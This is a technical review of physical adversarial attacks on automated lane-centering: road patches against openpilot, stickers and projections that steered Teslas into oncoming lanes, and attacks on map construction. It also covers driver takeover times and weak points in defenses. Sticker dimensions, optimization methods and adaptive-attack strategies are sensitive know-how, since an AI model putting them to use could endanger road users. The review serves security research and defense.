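Several differences could explain why the driver in Chen and colleagues' study did so much better with the same reaction time. Zhou and colleagues' attacker waited until the car was within 10 cm of the edge of its lane and then steered it outward. A road patch cannot be timed this way. It also can affect the steering only through the lane detector, so an attack on the steering commands is closer to a worst case.

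On the other hand, Chen and colleagues' rules favored the driver. The 2.5 s began as soon as the car was predicted to come within 0.5 m of a lane line. Even without an attack, openpilot came that close in four of the six scenarios, so the driver may sometimes have begun to react before the car reached the patch. The attack also changed only the desired path, not the detected lane lines, so the lane departure warning could still work, whereas the false lane lines on the Camry kept it from sounding.

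The road also affects whether an attack causes a hazard. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the car was driving through a left-hand curve in a lane near the right guardrail. Attacks within openpilot's limits caused a hazard in all 240 runs when they steered the car right, but in only 90 of 240 when they steered it left.

### How fast real drivers take over

Even with a fixed reaction time, researchers have to choose when to start measuring it. In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, the drivers said they realized they had to act when the car was close to the center line or about to cross it. The researchers therefore measured reaction times from the moment the car began to cross the line, and these ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 s.

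If drivers responded to a patch in the same way, they would start to react only when the car reached the line. The car would take 0.9 s to get there and the drivers 1.18 to 1.74 s to react, so they would begin to steer 2.1 to 2.6 s after the attack began. This is close to the 2.5 s that Sato and colleagues borrowed from braking, though for a different reason. But a patch could also alert drivers sooner, because it turns the steering wheel on a road where the wheel should stay still, whereas Paula and colleagues' car failed to turn tightly enough in a curve.

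Whether drivers are holding the wheel also affects how quickly they respond. Paula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers needed about 0.3 s just to put their hands back on it. In another experiment they cite, a sudden crosswind pushed the car toward the oncoming lane. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system took 1.27 s to steer, compared with 0.69 s for those driving themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) reports a simulator study in which drivers also responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when supervising a hands-off system than when driving manually.

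Drivers did much better in the experiment by Mole and colleagues, where they left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But they had been told to watch for the car leaving the road, and every 15-second trial contained a steering fault, though sometimes a negligible one. The simulation also treated the car as a single point, which gave it more room on the road than a real car has.

From these trials, Mole and colleagues built a statistical model of when drivers respond. If the car would leave the road $T$ seconds after the fault, the model's average reaction time is approximately

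$$RT \approx 0.64\,T - 0.33 .$$

For a fault that leaves 2.5 s, the formula gives 1.3 s, enough time to respond before the car leaves the road. For an attack that takes 0.9 s, it gives an implausibly fast 0.25 s. The researchers note that drivers in earlier laboratory studies needed about 1 to 2 s even for obvious, urgent steering failures. The formula therefore shouldn't be used for an attack as fast as the dirty road patch.

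Drivers can't count on a timely warning either. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their lane-centering systems could not handle. The cars asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 s and 0.47 s before leaving the lane, while the average reaction to such a request takes about 2.72 s, according to the study. These failures involved no attack, but the warnings came about as late as the Camry's collision warning.

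A driver who is already holding the wheel may stop a swerve without having to react. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) said that the system automatically disengages if it jerks the wheel while your hands are on it. Similarly, according to Zhou and colleagues, a driver can easily override openpilot by applying less than 3 Nm of extra torque to the steering wheel. The simulated drivers did nothing until their reaction time had passed, so the simulations could not show this effect. Researchers could measure it with trace injection by comparing drives with hands on and off the wheel.

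### Would drivers take over before they reach the patch?

A driver who distrusts a stained patch of road could take over before the attack begins. To investigate this, Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience online, 79 of whom had used a lane-centering system. The participants imagined that such a system was steering and looked at images of a local road, taken from the driver's position 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 s before the attack would succeed. For each image, they said whether they would take over. They also saw a patch without stains as a control.

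Even with the brightest stains, less than 25% chose to take over in the last image, just before the attack would begin to take effect. At 2.5 s, less than 20% did. With the two fainter patterns, less than 15% did, about the same as for the clean patch. Drivers also had little reason to be suspicious. Sato and colleagues report in their conference slides that none of the manuals they checked from 11 companies listed dirty road patches among the conditions that lane centering can't handle.

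These figures come from participants who looked at still images, without a steering wheel, and said what they would do. They also answered repeated questions about taking over, which may have made them more cautious than they would be on a real drive. Sato and colleagues expect fewer takeovers in practice, partly because a patch on a highway is farther away and harder to see at the same number of seconds before the attack succeeds.

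The choice of participants biases the result in the other direction. The researchers accepted only people who said they would not take over on the same road without a patch. This makes sense for an attack on people who trust lane centering, but it leaves out the most cautious drivers. The survey also ended before the car began to swerve, so it didn't measure how quickly people would respond once the steering wheel moved.

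Even a takeover rate of 15% to 25% would matter to an attacker, because those drivers would be steering manually when they reached the patch. The 97.5% success rate from the replay tests applies only to cars with lane centering still on.

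## Tests on Tesla and other production cars

In the Camry experiment, recorded data replaced the car's camera feed. A few research teams have instead placed misleading markings in front of production cars, so each car's own camera, lane detector and controller responded to them. Nearly all of these tests used Teslas, and much of the published evidence comes from single filmed drives.

### Erasing a lane line

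Tencent's Keen Security Lab developed the sticker attack. Its paper *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 that ran version 2018.6.1 of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla calls the lane-centering function Autosteer.

The lane detector was part of a large neural network that also performed many other tasks. It turned a camera image of 1280 by 960 pixels into a lane image of 640 by 416 pixels, in which a higher value meant greater confidence that the pixel belonged to a lane line. Other software discarded false detections, joined the remaining points into lines and added them to a map of the car's surroundings, which the controller used to steer.

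The lab first tried to make a real lane line disappear. In stored camera images, strong noise on the left line removed it from the lane image, but weaker noise barely changed the lane image. Patches around the line also removed it. The researchers then laid similar patches around a real line on the ground, and the car's central display showed only the right lane line. They read the result from this display and do not report how the car steered.

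Even the smallest patches that worked seemed too obvious for a driver to miss, so the lab judged the lane detector robust against this attack. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lane lines.

The patches did erase the line, so this verdict depends on the driver as much as on the detector. A driver who sees a strange marking may not react to it, just as most participants in the survey by Sato and colleagues would not have taken over. The lab didn't find smaller patches that worked, but some may still work. A poor search can miss them, as in some of the painted-line tests by Boloor and colleagues.

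### Stickers at an intersection

A network that has learned to recognize broken and faint lane lines may mistake other marks for lane lines. The lab drew three tiny squares on the road in a camera image, and the detector output a lane line there with high confidence.

The researchers then stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lane lines stop, and let the car drive through with Autosteer on:

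1. The car approached the intersection between its normal lane lines.
2. In the intersection, the detector output the row of stickers as the continuation of the car's right lane line. The row led to the left, and the car followed it.
3. On the far side, the car arrived to the left of the center line. The detector now output this line as the right edge of the car's lane.
4. The car continued in the oncoming lane.

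The stickers only had to work until the car crossed the intersection, because the real center line then kept it in the wrong lane. A dirty road patch, by contrast, has to overcome the real lane lines, which help the car recover once the patch ends.

Sophos, a security company, describes the setting as a controlled environment and notes that the car did not prompt the driver for permission, as Autopilot is supposed to do before changing lanes. Presumably, this was because the car was staying within the lane lines it detected. In the same way, the false lane lines in the Camry silenced its lane departure warning.

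The lab's report does not give the stickers' size, the car's speed, the number of runs or the result of a run without stickers. The lab concluded that the car's driving decisions depended only on the lane lines its camera detected, and that the car should have ignored a line leading into the oncoming lane. The drive clearly supports the second conclusion but is weaker evidence for the first, because other sensors could have contributed without changing the outcome.

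### Searching for the best sticker

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues replaced trial and error with an automatic search. They came from Keen Security Lab, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University. They again tested a Model S 75 with software 2018.6.1, so the paper adds detail about that version but does not show whether later versions had the same weakness.

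The search required the lane detector's input camera image and output lane image, which the researchers obtained by analyzing their own car's software. They treated the detector itself as a black box. The finished stickers were meant to work on any car with the same lane detector, without tampering with the car.

Jing and colleagues described the markings by their number, the gap between them, and each marking's length, width, distance ahead of the camera, sideways distance, rotation angle and added brightness. They measured lengths in centimeters and angles in degrees. A camera model, corrected for lens distortion, converted these measurements into pixels for the digital tests. Once the search had found a good marking, the researchers could use its measurements directly to lay it out on the ground.

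A good marking had to be hard for a driver to see but produce a strong false line. For a marking $x$, the researchers defined the score

$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)} .$$

$V_{\text{lane}}$ is the sum of the pixel values of the false line in the lane image. $V_{\text{perturb}}$ is the brightness added to the camera image, summed over all pixels of the marking. If no false line appears, the score is zero.

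Because the score is a ratio, it strongly favors faint markings. A marking that is half as visible and produces a line three quarters as strong scores 50% higher, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the car will follow the line. The score also measures visibility only by pixels and brightness, though a driver may notice a strip because of its shape or position.

Jing and colleagues compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimization found the highest-scoring markings. This method tries many candidate markings at once. In each round, it shifts every candidate toward that candidate's own best version so far and toward the best version of any candidate. They used it to search for a single marking in five camera images that showed no lane line on the left.

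| Scene | Width | Length | Distance ahead | Distance to the left | Added brightness (of 255) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground | 1 cm | 117 cm | 15.3 m | 2.2 m | 12 | 579 |
| Clean, bright ground, other objects in view | 5 cm | 59 cm | 13.4 m | 2.3 m | 28 | 177 |
| Clean, dark ground, other objects in view | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12.5 m | 1.5 m | 12 | 315 |
| Clean, dark ground in a garage | 1 cm | 133 cm | 11.7 m | 1.8 m | 7 | 563 |
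| Dirty, bright ground, other objects in view | 1 cm | 83 cm | 10.1 m | 2.4 m | 25 | 108 |

All five markings are long and narrow, like a lane line. Clean ground without other objects gave by far the highest scores. If the camera image spans roughly 50°, a strip 1 cm wide is only about one pixel wide at these distances. Its brightness in a real image then depends on how it lines up with the pixels, so a digital test can easily get the brightness wrong.

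Jing and colleagues also tried one to five markings at angles from 0° to 30° on each side of the car. The number of markings made little difference, but on the left, the average score fell from 466 for straight markings to 268 for markings at 30°. This makes an attack at an intersection harder, because the attacker needs a line that leads the car away from its course.

### What the stickers did on the ground

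In the first physical trial, Jing and colleagues tested white stickers, all 1 cm wide, on the left side of the car. One setup used a single sticker 1.5 m long, and the other used two 40 cm stickers with a 70 cm gap between them. The single sticker covered 150 cm², about the area of a postcard, while the smallest patches in the main dirty road tests covered about 130 m².

The researchers drove toward the stickers from 15 m to 3 m away and recorded 60 lane images, one every 20 cm on average. They repeated this with the stickers at 0°, 15° and 30°, and in bright and dark surroundings.

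The single straight sticker produced a false line over the whole distance, strongest between 5 and 12 m. The pair of stickers worked best between 5 and 7 m. Stickers at 15° or 30° produced clearly weaker lines. Darkness did not weaken the attack, and at distances of 7 m or more it made the false line from the pair stronger.

This trial measured only the detector's output. Jing and colleagues give no threshold above which Autopilot would follow a line, so the measurements do not show which of these stickers would have changed the car's course.

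The stickers were also brighter than the markings from the search, because the researchers could not reproduce a small increase in brightness on a real road and used plain white instead. They say a driver could hardly notice the stickers and support this with a photograph from the driver's position, but they did not ask any drivers.

In the second trial, Jing and colleagues placed stickers at a crossroads, switched on Autosteer and filmed the drive. The car swerved, followed the false line and continued in the oncoming lane, 5.1 m to the side of its correct course. Its average speed was above 40 km/h, and nobody intervened.

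The deviation is about seven times the highway threshold of 0.735 m from the replay tests, and the test was physical throughout, from the stickers to the car's steering. But the paper describes only one such drive. It does not give the number of attempts, the size of the stickers at the crossroads or the car's path through the same intersection without them. The missing comparison matters most, because a car that steers by lane lines may wander where the lines stop, even without stickers. The 2019 report describes the same behavior in the same kind of place, which makes a coincidence unlikely, but it comes from the same lab, which tested the same software version.

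The result also applies specifically to places with no lane line, where the stickers supplied one. On a marked road, an attack has to work despite the real lines. In replay tests on roads with normal markings, drawn lines were a weak attack on openpilot.

### How long the swerve took

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have prevented the swerve, because the car deviated by 5.1 m in 0.918 s and drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 s to react to an unexpected event.

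The 0.918 s seems to come from a calculation and not from the film. A car at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, that is already driving at 30° to its lane moves sideways at half its speed, and

$$\frac{5.1}{11.1 \times \sin 30^\circ} \approx 0.918\ \text{s}.$$

A real car has to turn before it can move sideways. To move 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 s from straight-ahead driving, it would need a constant sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary tires can supply. It would also have no time to straighten out.

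A more realistic estimate assumes that the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² for the first half of the swerve and straightens out at the same rate in the second half. The swerve then takes 2.6 s, during which the car travels about 29 m. A driver who reacts in 1.20 to 1.35 s, the reaction times that Jing and colleagues cite, could begin to steer about halfway through the swerve, when the car has moved 2.2 to 2.7 m sideways. This might keep the car from moving the full 5.1 m, but it could already be partly in the path of oncoming traffic.

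Measuring the car's position in each frame of the film could settle the question. This would also show when the steering wheel began to turn, which may be the first warning a driver notices.

### Tesla's reply

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response on its web page about the 2019 research. Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings, for example by putting tape on the road, and called the result "not a real-world concern". It wrote that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla did not dispute that the stickers had changed the car's behavior.

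Tesla also mentioned two security updates, from 2017 and 2018, but only in reply to another part of the research, in which the lab broke into the car's software and steered with a gamepad. Tesla mentioned no fix in its comment on the stickers. When Jing and colleagues reported their findings, Tesla confirmed that the attack can change the behavior of a car with Autosteer on. The company repeated that drivers must pay full attention and again mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

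Tesla is right that a driver can override the system. Doing so takes little effort, and the car at the crossroads was slow enough that an attentive driver could have intervened during the swerve. But drivers may not override a car in time, and none did in the simulator experiment by Paula and colleagues.

The argument that the scene is unrealistic is partly convincing, because an attacker would have to place stickers at a suitable intersection and wait for a Tesla with Autosteer on. The tests don't show that anyone has done this to a stranger's car.

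Misleading road markings also occur without an attacker. In 2018, a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California, and its driver died. The Washington Post reported in *In 2018 crash, Tesla’s Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) that a lane line at the site had faded, and that a Tesla engineer testified that the system follows painted lines. Tesla warns in the manual page *Lane Assist* that faded lane markings can affect Autopilot. The sticker tests are therefore also relevant to ordinary safety, since they show how little paint can be enough for the detector to output a line.

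### Projected lane lines

A projector can create a false lane line without leaving anything on the road. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) tested such projections, which they call phantoms, on a driver-assistance device, the Mobileye 630 PRO, and on a Tesla Model X with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware. They ran the lane test on the Tesla while it drove on Autopilot.

The researchers projected lane lines that veered toward the other side of the road. The car followed them and crossed the yellow center line, according to the team's summary, which Paganini (2020) reprinted in *Phantom of the ADAS*. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that the driver then braked and took over, and describes this as exactly what should happen. The driver's reaction is weak support for Tesla's argument about overriding, though,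 because this driver was worried about the car and watching for trouble. Taking over also cut the drive short, so nobody knows how far the car would have gone.

The equipment was cheap. One of the projectors had a resolution of only 854 by 480 pixels and a brightness of 100 lumens, which adds 20 lux to the road surface when spread over a 5 m² image. This can stand out at night, but even daytime shade is about a thousand times as bright. Jing and colleagues likewise say that phantoms work only in the dark, and add that drivers can easily notice them.

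Nassi and colleagues also projected a person onto the road, and the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph. They suspect that Tesla designed its software to respond to an object the camera detects even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing, because ignoring a real person would be worse than slowing for a fake one. A sensor that measures depth can expose a projected person because the image is flat, but it can't distinguish a projected lane line from real paint, which is also flat.

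A later version of the research, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), deals with objects and road signs that appear for a fraction of a second, and adds a Tesla with the newer version 3 hardware. The published drive across the center line comes from the earlier version of the research and used the older hardware.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No lane-attack paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the sticker test on a production car with current software. The version tested, 2018.6.1, is now more than eight years old. Newer studies have used other targets. Chen and colleagues altered openpilot's output in a simulator, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* scored photographs of traffic cones, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used small robots.

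The closest recent test used a full-size car that the researchers had equipped themselves. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked online map construction, in which a neural network combines images from cameras all around the car into a map of road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings.

Lou and colleagues found that such networks tend to draw both sides of a road with the same shape. At a fork, where one road edge curves away and the other continues straight, the networks sometimes drew both as straight. Even without an attack, the popular model MapTR made this kind of mistake in about a third of 100 recorded scenes.

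To trigger the mistake deliberately, the researchers put either a flashlight or a printed board beside the road. The 3,000-lumen flashlight blinded part of the camera's view, and the 1 by 1 m board carried an optimized pattern. The researchers calculated where to put the flashlight or board to make a turn either vanish from the map or appear too early. A turn that appeared too early could lead a car into the curb.

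The researchers tested eight forks, splits and merges. At each one, the car collected images with and without the interference, and the researchers then ran MapTR on the images. They examined only the resulting maps, and the car did not steer by them.

| Interference | Turn missing from the map | Turn mapped too early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Flashlight | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Printed board | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

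The evidence for missing turns is strong despite the small number of scenes, but the evidence for early turns is weak. If three failures fell at random among eight clean and eight attacked scenes, all three would fall in attacked scenes 10% of the time.

Lou and colleagues also tested a randomly placed flashlight at one fork. It distorted the map only slightly and did not remove the turn, so the calculated position mattered. A passing vehicle that hid the turn could also remove it from the map, without any flashlight or board. At night, the camera could hardly see the board, so only the flashlight worked, and only for hiding a turn.

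The interference faded once the car had passed the flashlight or board, and the researchers chose one target frame per scene. A real car would have more frames to correct its map. To estimate the effect on driving, Lou and colleagues gave maps from 100 recorded scenes to a route planner. The share of scenes in which it could not reach at least one destination rose from 27% to 44% under attack. The tests were digital, and the planner was not part of a production car.

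Lou and colleagues did not test any commercial systems, but they expect them to have the same weakness, since straight and symmetrical roads dominate real driving and therefore training data. They acknowledge that these systems may filter noise and smooth the car's path, and that an attacker might have to account for this.

### Legal, safety and access limits

False markings on an open road endanger other drivers, and Lou and colleagues note that placing objects on a road often violates traffic regulations. They therefore tested on closed roads in an industrial park, with special permission. Nassi and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could project images from a drone, but because of drone laws, a person held the projector in the Tesla tests. The Tesla's drive across the center line therefore doesn't show that a hovering drone could keep the projected lines steady enough.

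Tests on closed roads still require supervision. In the map tests, one team member operated the car. Another watched for pedestrians and traffic and held a remote control for the emergency brake. A third handled the flashlight and board and kept the bright light out of people's eyes. If a test sends a car into the oncoming lane, that lane must be empty, so the test can't demonstrate a collision with oncoming traffic.

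These precautions limit what a test can measure. If the driver brakes when the car swerves, as in the projector test, the results don't show where the car would have gone. If the driver lets the car continue, as at the crossroads, there is no human reaction to measure. The driver also expects the attack in both cases, so even a measured reaction time would not apply to an ordinary driver.

Speed is another limit. The fastest of these drives with a reported speed was at a little over 40 km/h. A highway test would need a much longer closed road and more room beside the lane, because the bicycle-model formula predicts that a faster car will leave its lane sooner.

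Lack of access to the car's software may be the biggest obstacle for independent researchers. A particle swarm search with 50 candidates and 30 rounds needs 1,500 evaluations. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's related attack on Tesla's automatic wipers, each evaluation on the car's computer took at least a second. At that rate the search would take at least 25 minutes, but laying out 1,500 different stickers and driving up to each one would be impractical. Researchers without software access can place markings by hand and watch the display and the car's path. If the car doesn't respond to the markings, they can't tell whether the detector missed them, later software discarded them or the controller overrode them.

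In 2018, Tesla closed the security hole that the lab had used, so another team could not simply repeat the search on a newer software version. Modifying the car can also give its maker a reason to dismiss the results. According to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020), Tesla would not comment on Nassi and colleagues' findings because they had changed the car's configuration by using an experimental stop-sign function in some tests. That objection applies more to the sign tests than to the tests with projected lane lines. A team could avoid it by repeating the final drives in an unmodified car, with and without the markings, and publishing the software version and every run.

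## Testing whether a defense works

Researchers often test a defense by switching it on and repeating an attack that worked before. Almost any software change can look like a defense in this kind of test. For example, swapping one openpilot model for another would have stopped more than a third of the patches that Sato and colleagues optimized, although none of the models was a defense. The attacker would only have to optimize new patches for the new model.

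A defense therefore has to be tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and optimizes against it. If the defense is an image filter, the attacker passes every candidate patch through the filter before the lane detector. If the filter has no useful gradients, as with JPEG compression, the attacker can run the real filter to get the image and use a smooth approximation of the filter to calculate the gradients. If the filter adds random noise, the attacker averages over many draws of the noise.

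The car also has to drive normally with the defense on. A filter that turned every frame black would hide every misleading road marking, but the car could no longer find its lane.

A defense must be fast because openpilot processes a frame every 50 ms. According to Sun and colleagues, defenses that clean each frame with an image-generating diffusion model take about 200 ms per frame. A car at 65 mph travels 5.8 m in that time. The LGSVL simulator bridge would hide this delay, so researchers have to time the defense on the car's own computer.

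Errors that look harmless in single frames can add up on the road. If a defense made the front wheels point 0.1° too far left, a car at 65 mph would drift 0.28 m in one second and 1.1 m in two without correction, according to the bicycle model. The controller would normally steer back, but only a closed-loop test shows whether it still does so with the defense on.

### Five image filters

Sato and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for five filters that need no retraining of the lane detector:

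- **JPEG compression**, at six quality settings from 1 to 50.
- **Bit-depth reduction**, which leaves fewer brightness levels per color, from 7 bits down to 2.
- **Gaussian noise**, added to every pixel at several strengths.
- **Median blurring**, which replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square 5 to 20 pixels wide.
- **An autoencoder**, a neural network that compresses the image and reconstructs it, in four designs. The researchers trained it on other driving images from the same dataset.

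They reused the 80 scenarios and the success criteria from their main test of the dirty road patch. For every setting, they recorded the attack success rate and the benign-case success rate, which is the share of attack-free trials in which the car stayed in its lane with the filter on.

Every filter lowered the attack success rate at some settings, but those settings also lowered the success rate of attack-free driving. At settings that kept attack-free driving at 100%, the attacks still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, so no filter stopped the attack in more than one of the 80 scenarios.

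Sato and colleagues suggest that such filters mainly disrupt pixel changes too small for people to see, but the stains on a patch are visible. A blur strong enough to remove the stains would probably also damage the lane lines, which are only a few pixels wide in the distance.

These tests used motion-model replay, and the researchers do not report adapting the patches to the filters. This strengthens the negative result, because an attacker who knew about the filter should do at least as well. If one of the filters had stopped most of the patches, the researchers would have had to optimize new ones against it before concluding that it worked, since a defense that stops an old attack may still fail against an adapted one.

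The 100% result in the attack-free test is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from less than seven minutes of distinct driving. A filter that caused one lane departure per hour would pass such a test about 90% of the time.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* likewise found that input filters gave only limited protection against the strips of light used in its attack. The attack also made a full-size car with a Comma 3X leave its lane.

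### Using the detector's uncertainty

Another approach is to make the rest of the system more careful, since the lane detector will sometimes be wrong. It began with an observation in *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues. When they ran openpilot in LGSVL, its confidence in both lane lines dropped when the car was about 10 m from a dirty road patch, before it began to swerve.

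openpilot's weighting by confidence did not help, because it shifted weight to the predicted driving path, which the patch had also bent.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, turned this observation into a defense. It estimates two kinds of uncertainty for each of the 192 points on a lane line. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the image. The network learns to predict it, together with the point's position, by minimizing

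$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\log \sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{data}}^2},$$

where $y$ is the true position and $\mu$ the predicted one. A large $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ reduces the penalty for a wrong position but adds a penalty of its own, so the network does best by reporting a large uncertainty only when it is likely to be wrong.

Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. To estimate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same frame, each time with a random 20% of the units in certain layers switched off, and calculates how much the 20 results vary. The total is

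$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 .$$

When openpilot's confidence falls below a threshold, this uncertainty affects planning and control as follows:

1. The software looks through the outputs for the last seven frames, or 0.35 s, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
2. It moves each lane line inward by its uncertainty. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular safe area.
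3. The planner averages the two shifted lines and gives more weight to the more certain one. It then mixes the result with openpilot's original path. The lower the confidence, the less the original path counts.
4. The controller follows this new path, with an added penalty for coming close to the shifted lines.
5. The car brakes hard until it reaches a set minimum speed.

(The printed pseudocode for the planner has the confidence test the wrong way round. Anyone who copied it would switch off the new path during an attack.)

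### What the 55% to 90% measures

Jiao and colleagues first tested the defense with motion-model replay on a straight four-lane highway at 20 m/s (45 mph). Without the defense, the patch moved the car more than 1.5 m sideways. The defense reduced the deviation by about 67%, to roughly half a meter. The car also stayed in the center of its lane with the defense on and no attack.

They then connected openpilot to LGSVL using the bridge that Sato and colleagues had built. They placed patches 40, 80 or 120 m down the road and let the attack alter 25% to 100% of a patch's pixels. The maximum lateral deviation was 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original openpilot and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the defense. The defense reduced the deviation by 55% to 91%, depending on the patch (55% to 90% in the paper's summary).

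The 55% to 90% figure is the reduction in how many meters the car moved, not the share of attacks the defense stopped. The defense stopped every attack by the highway threshold of 0.735 m, but a car that still moved 0.4 m would have left its lane by the local-road threshold of 0.285 m.

Part of the improvement in LGSVL may come from braking, because a slower car moves sideways less for the same steering. The replay test could not change the car's speed, so its 67% is a better measure of the effect of the new planning and steering.

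A false alarm could also cause a rear-end collision if a shadow or worn paint makes the car brake hard on an open highway. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often confidence falls below the threshold on ordinary roads. The defense ran at about 20 frames a second, just fast enough for openpilot, so it would fall behind on a slower in-car computer.

They report no attack optimized against the defense, and an attacker could exploit its design in several ways. The simplest is to bend the detected lane lines while keeping openpilot's confidence high, so that the defense never switches on. Storing earlier frames also helps only briefly, because after 0.35 s under attack, all seven stored frames were captured during the attack. One of the patches was 96 m long, and a car at 20 m/s takes 4.8 s to cross it.

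The planner itself might even help an attacker. Suppose that the lane is 3.6 m wide and a patch makes the left line three times as uncertain as the right one, 0.9 m against 0.3 m. The shifted lines then lie 0.9 m to the left and 1.5 m to the right of the lane center. The planner gives them weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so their average lies

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.9 - \tfrac34 \times 1.5 = -0.9\ \text{m},$$

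or 0.9 m to the right of the center. If openpilot's confidence is 0.2 and its original path is perfectly centered, the final path still lies 0.72 m to the right, almost at the highway threshold. The controller's penalty for approaching the lines would push the car back to some extent. But an attacker might be able to steer the car by blurring one line, without bending either of them.

### Checking each detected line

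*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) tests its defense against an adaptive attack, but only on still images. The defense checks the lane detector's output without changing the detector. For each detected line, it cuts out a narrow strip of the camera image along the line and straightens it into a 128-by-40-pixel image. A small neural network then classifies the strip as a real or fake lane line.

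The researchers trained this network on real lines from the TuSimple benchmark and on fake ones that branch off from them. They tested it with the lane detector LaneNet against two kinds of attack. One changed every pixel slightly, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The other changed a small square with no limit on brightness. In one version, the square shrank with distance, as a patch about 3 feet wide on the road would appear to.

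The adaptive attack first changed the image until LaneNet detected the fake line, then changed the strip along that line until the checking network accepted it as real. The table shows the share of fake lines that the defense missed at four levels of false alarms.

| Real lines wrongly rejected | Missed: whole image, not adaptive | Missed: whole image, adaptive | Missed: road patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
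| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the results at a false alarm rate of about 5%, where the defense caught at least 90% of fake lines in every test. That rate would be hard to accept in a car, because with two lane lines and 20 frames a second, the defense would reject a real line twice a second on average. At a 1% rate, it would still reject one every 2.5 seconds on average, and it missed half of the fake lines in the adaptive attack on the whole image.

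To reduce false alarms, a car could wait until the network rejected the same line in three consecutive frames. False alarms at the 5% level would then occur about once every 200 s if errors were independent from frame to frame. But worn paint looks much the same in the next frame, so errors probably cluster, and only tests on continuous driving can measure how much.

The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. The researchers could not compute gradients through the straightening step, so the second stage did not account for its effect on the first. Repeating the two stages up to four times made the attack less successful, and the researchers left a better attack to future work.

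The patch results need even more caution. The patches changed LaneNet's output only near the patch and rarely produced the complete line the attacker wanted, so the researchers tested strips cut out along the intended fake line instead of the line LaneNet detected. Much of each strip may have shown ordinary road, which would be easy to reject.

The defense slowed the system only slightly, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. But Xu and colleagues don't specify what a car should do after rejecting a line, and someone would have to decide that before running a closed-loop test.

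### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have tested defenses in closed loops, but mostly with attacks that ignore the defense. In their MetaDrive study, Chen and colleagues gave openpilot a backup controller, a neural network that had learned from attack-free driving to predict the right steering and gas. The software compares its output with openpilot's at every step. If $\delta$ is the difference and $b$ a small allowance for normal disagreement, the accumulated error is

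$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + \delta_t - b).$$

The backup controller takes over when $S$ exceeds a threshold. It prevented 40% of the accidents in the lane attack, fewer than the simulated driver did with a 2.5 s reaction time. The test conditions favored the controller, because the researchers assumed that it received correct data from an independent sensor.

A test has to count every kind of accident, or it can make a defense look much better than it is. Against the distance attack, the backup controller cut collisions with the vehicle ahead from 99 to 2 in 120 runs, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 21 to 79.

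An adaptive attacker could replace the preset changes with ones that keep the difference just below $b$, so that $S$ never grows. Whether such a small error could still push the car out of its lane depends on the value of $b$. Chen and colleagues also report attack-free driving only for openpilot without the backup controller, so we don't know how many accidents the controller itself would cause.

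Image filters can introduce large errors too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Random resizing, padding or noise cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34 m to 5 m at close range. But on frames with harmless noise, the same defense shifted the estimate by 24 m for vehicles 60 to 80 m away, where the error without it was 0.14 m.

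Zhang and colleagues retrained lane detectors on difficult images made by mixing the regions that most and least affected the detector's output. This raised accuracy under shadows, reflections and similar disturbances by 4.23% on average, compared with 1.24% for other training methods. They also ran closed-loop tests with openpilot and small robots, but reported those results only for detectors without this retraining.

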